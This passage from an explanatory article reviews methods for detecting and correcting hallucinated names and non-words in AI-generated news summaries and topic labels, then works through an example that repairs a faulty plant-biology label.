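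*Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (Xie and Ni, 2026) describes a more cautious system. Two models compare each claim with the article, Wikipedia and web search results, and a third edits the summary only if the claim appears to contradict this evidence. In a test with 100 news summaries, the system left all 43 correct ones unchanged. But the average contradiction score of the 57 faulty summaries fell only from 72 to 69 out of 100, about as much as if the system had fully repaired two or three of them and left the rest unchanged. Each summary took about a minute to process.

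Three people also rated 50 summaries before and after the process, and the average score for factual reliability rose from 3.72 to 4.08 out of 5. This increase is hard to reconcile with so few edits. An average gain of 0.36 over 50 summaries is 18 points in total, so at least five summaries would have had to improve, even if each went from the lowest score to the highest.

Another drawback for checking faithfulness is that the method accepts evidence from outside the source. If the swimming pool really is in Leeds, a web search could confirm the name and the system would leave it in the summary. Outside evidence doesn't necessarily help with factual errors either. *Correcting Hallucinations in News Summaries* (2025) tested repairs on 819 news summaries. According to figures Xie and Ni quote from it, one method scored 60 out of 100 for factual accuracy when it searched the web with Bing and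 67 when it had the original article.

Automatic repairs are still unreliable, and the simple deletions that Belem and colleagues tried helped only a little. Deleting an unsupported name from a label is usually the safest choice, because the label becomes less specific but stays correct, as when "Leeds pool closure" becomes "Pool closure". Replacing the name makes sense only if the documents clearly give another name for the same person, place or thing.

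Doubtful cases should go to a person, ideally one who hasn't seen the model's answer. In *From dots to faces* (2025), a study of what people see in flickering light, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini label the topics but also wrote their own labels from the keywords and example sentences. They used their own labels in the figures and printed both sets in a table. Labelling every topic by hand is practical for a few dozen topics. With thousands, a person could label only those where the model's label contains a name absent from the source text, contains a possible non-word, or has a weak supporting passage.

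### From a faulty label to a corrected one

One group of plant-biology papers from Murray and colleagues has key terms that include "abscisic acid", "seed dormancy", "Arabidopsis" and "hypocotyl elongation". Abscisic acid is a plant hormone, and Arabidopsis is a small plant that biologists often study. The three prominent papers are:

- "The Mg-chelatase H subunit is an abscisic acid receptor"
- "Low phosphate activates STOP1-ALMT1 to rapidly inhibit root cell elongation"
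- "Abscisic acid signaling and crosstalk with phytohormones in regulation of environmental stress responses"

Suppose a model gives the group the faulty label "Abscisic acid control of dormination in rice seeds", invented for this example. The check searches the key terms and titles instead of the full papers. It ignores "of" and "in" and allows "seeds" to match "seed". It finds three of the remaining six words and lists "control", "dormination" and "rice" as absent.

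"Control" is a reasonable synonym for "regulation", which appears in the third title. "Dormination" is a non-word that could mean dormancy or its opposite, germination, so a reader could easily guess wrong. The key terms contain only "dormancy", so that is the right replacement. "Rice" has no support, so the checker deletes it. Replacing it with "Arabidopsis" would be a mistake unless the papers are mainly about that plant.

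The label is now "Abscisic acid control of seed dormancy", and the check finds four of its five words. But the checker also has to test whether the papers support the whole claim that abscisic acid controls seed dormancy. The claim is true in biology, but none of the titles or terms links the two. The checker can look for a supporting passage in the papers or choose a label without that claim.

| Label | Words found | Remaining problem |
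|---|---|---|
| Abscisic acid control of dormination in rice seeds | 3 of 6 | A non-word and an unsupported plant |
| Abscisic acid control of seed dormancy | 4 of 5 | No passage yet for "control" |
| Abscisic acid and seed dormancy | 4 of 4 | May not cover the whole group |

The second paper, on root growth in low-phosphate soil, doesn't obviously fit even the last label. It may be a highly cited exception. To find out, the checker can count the papers in the group that mention abscisic acid or dormancy, then read a few that mention neither.
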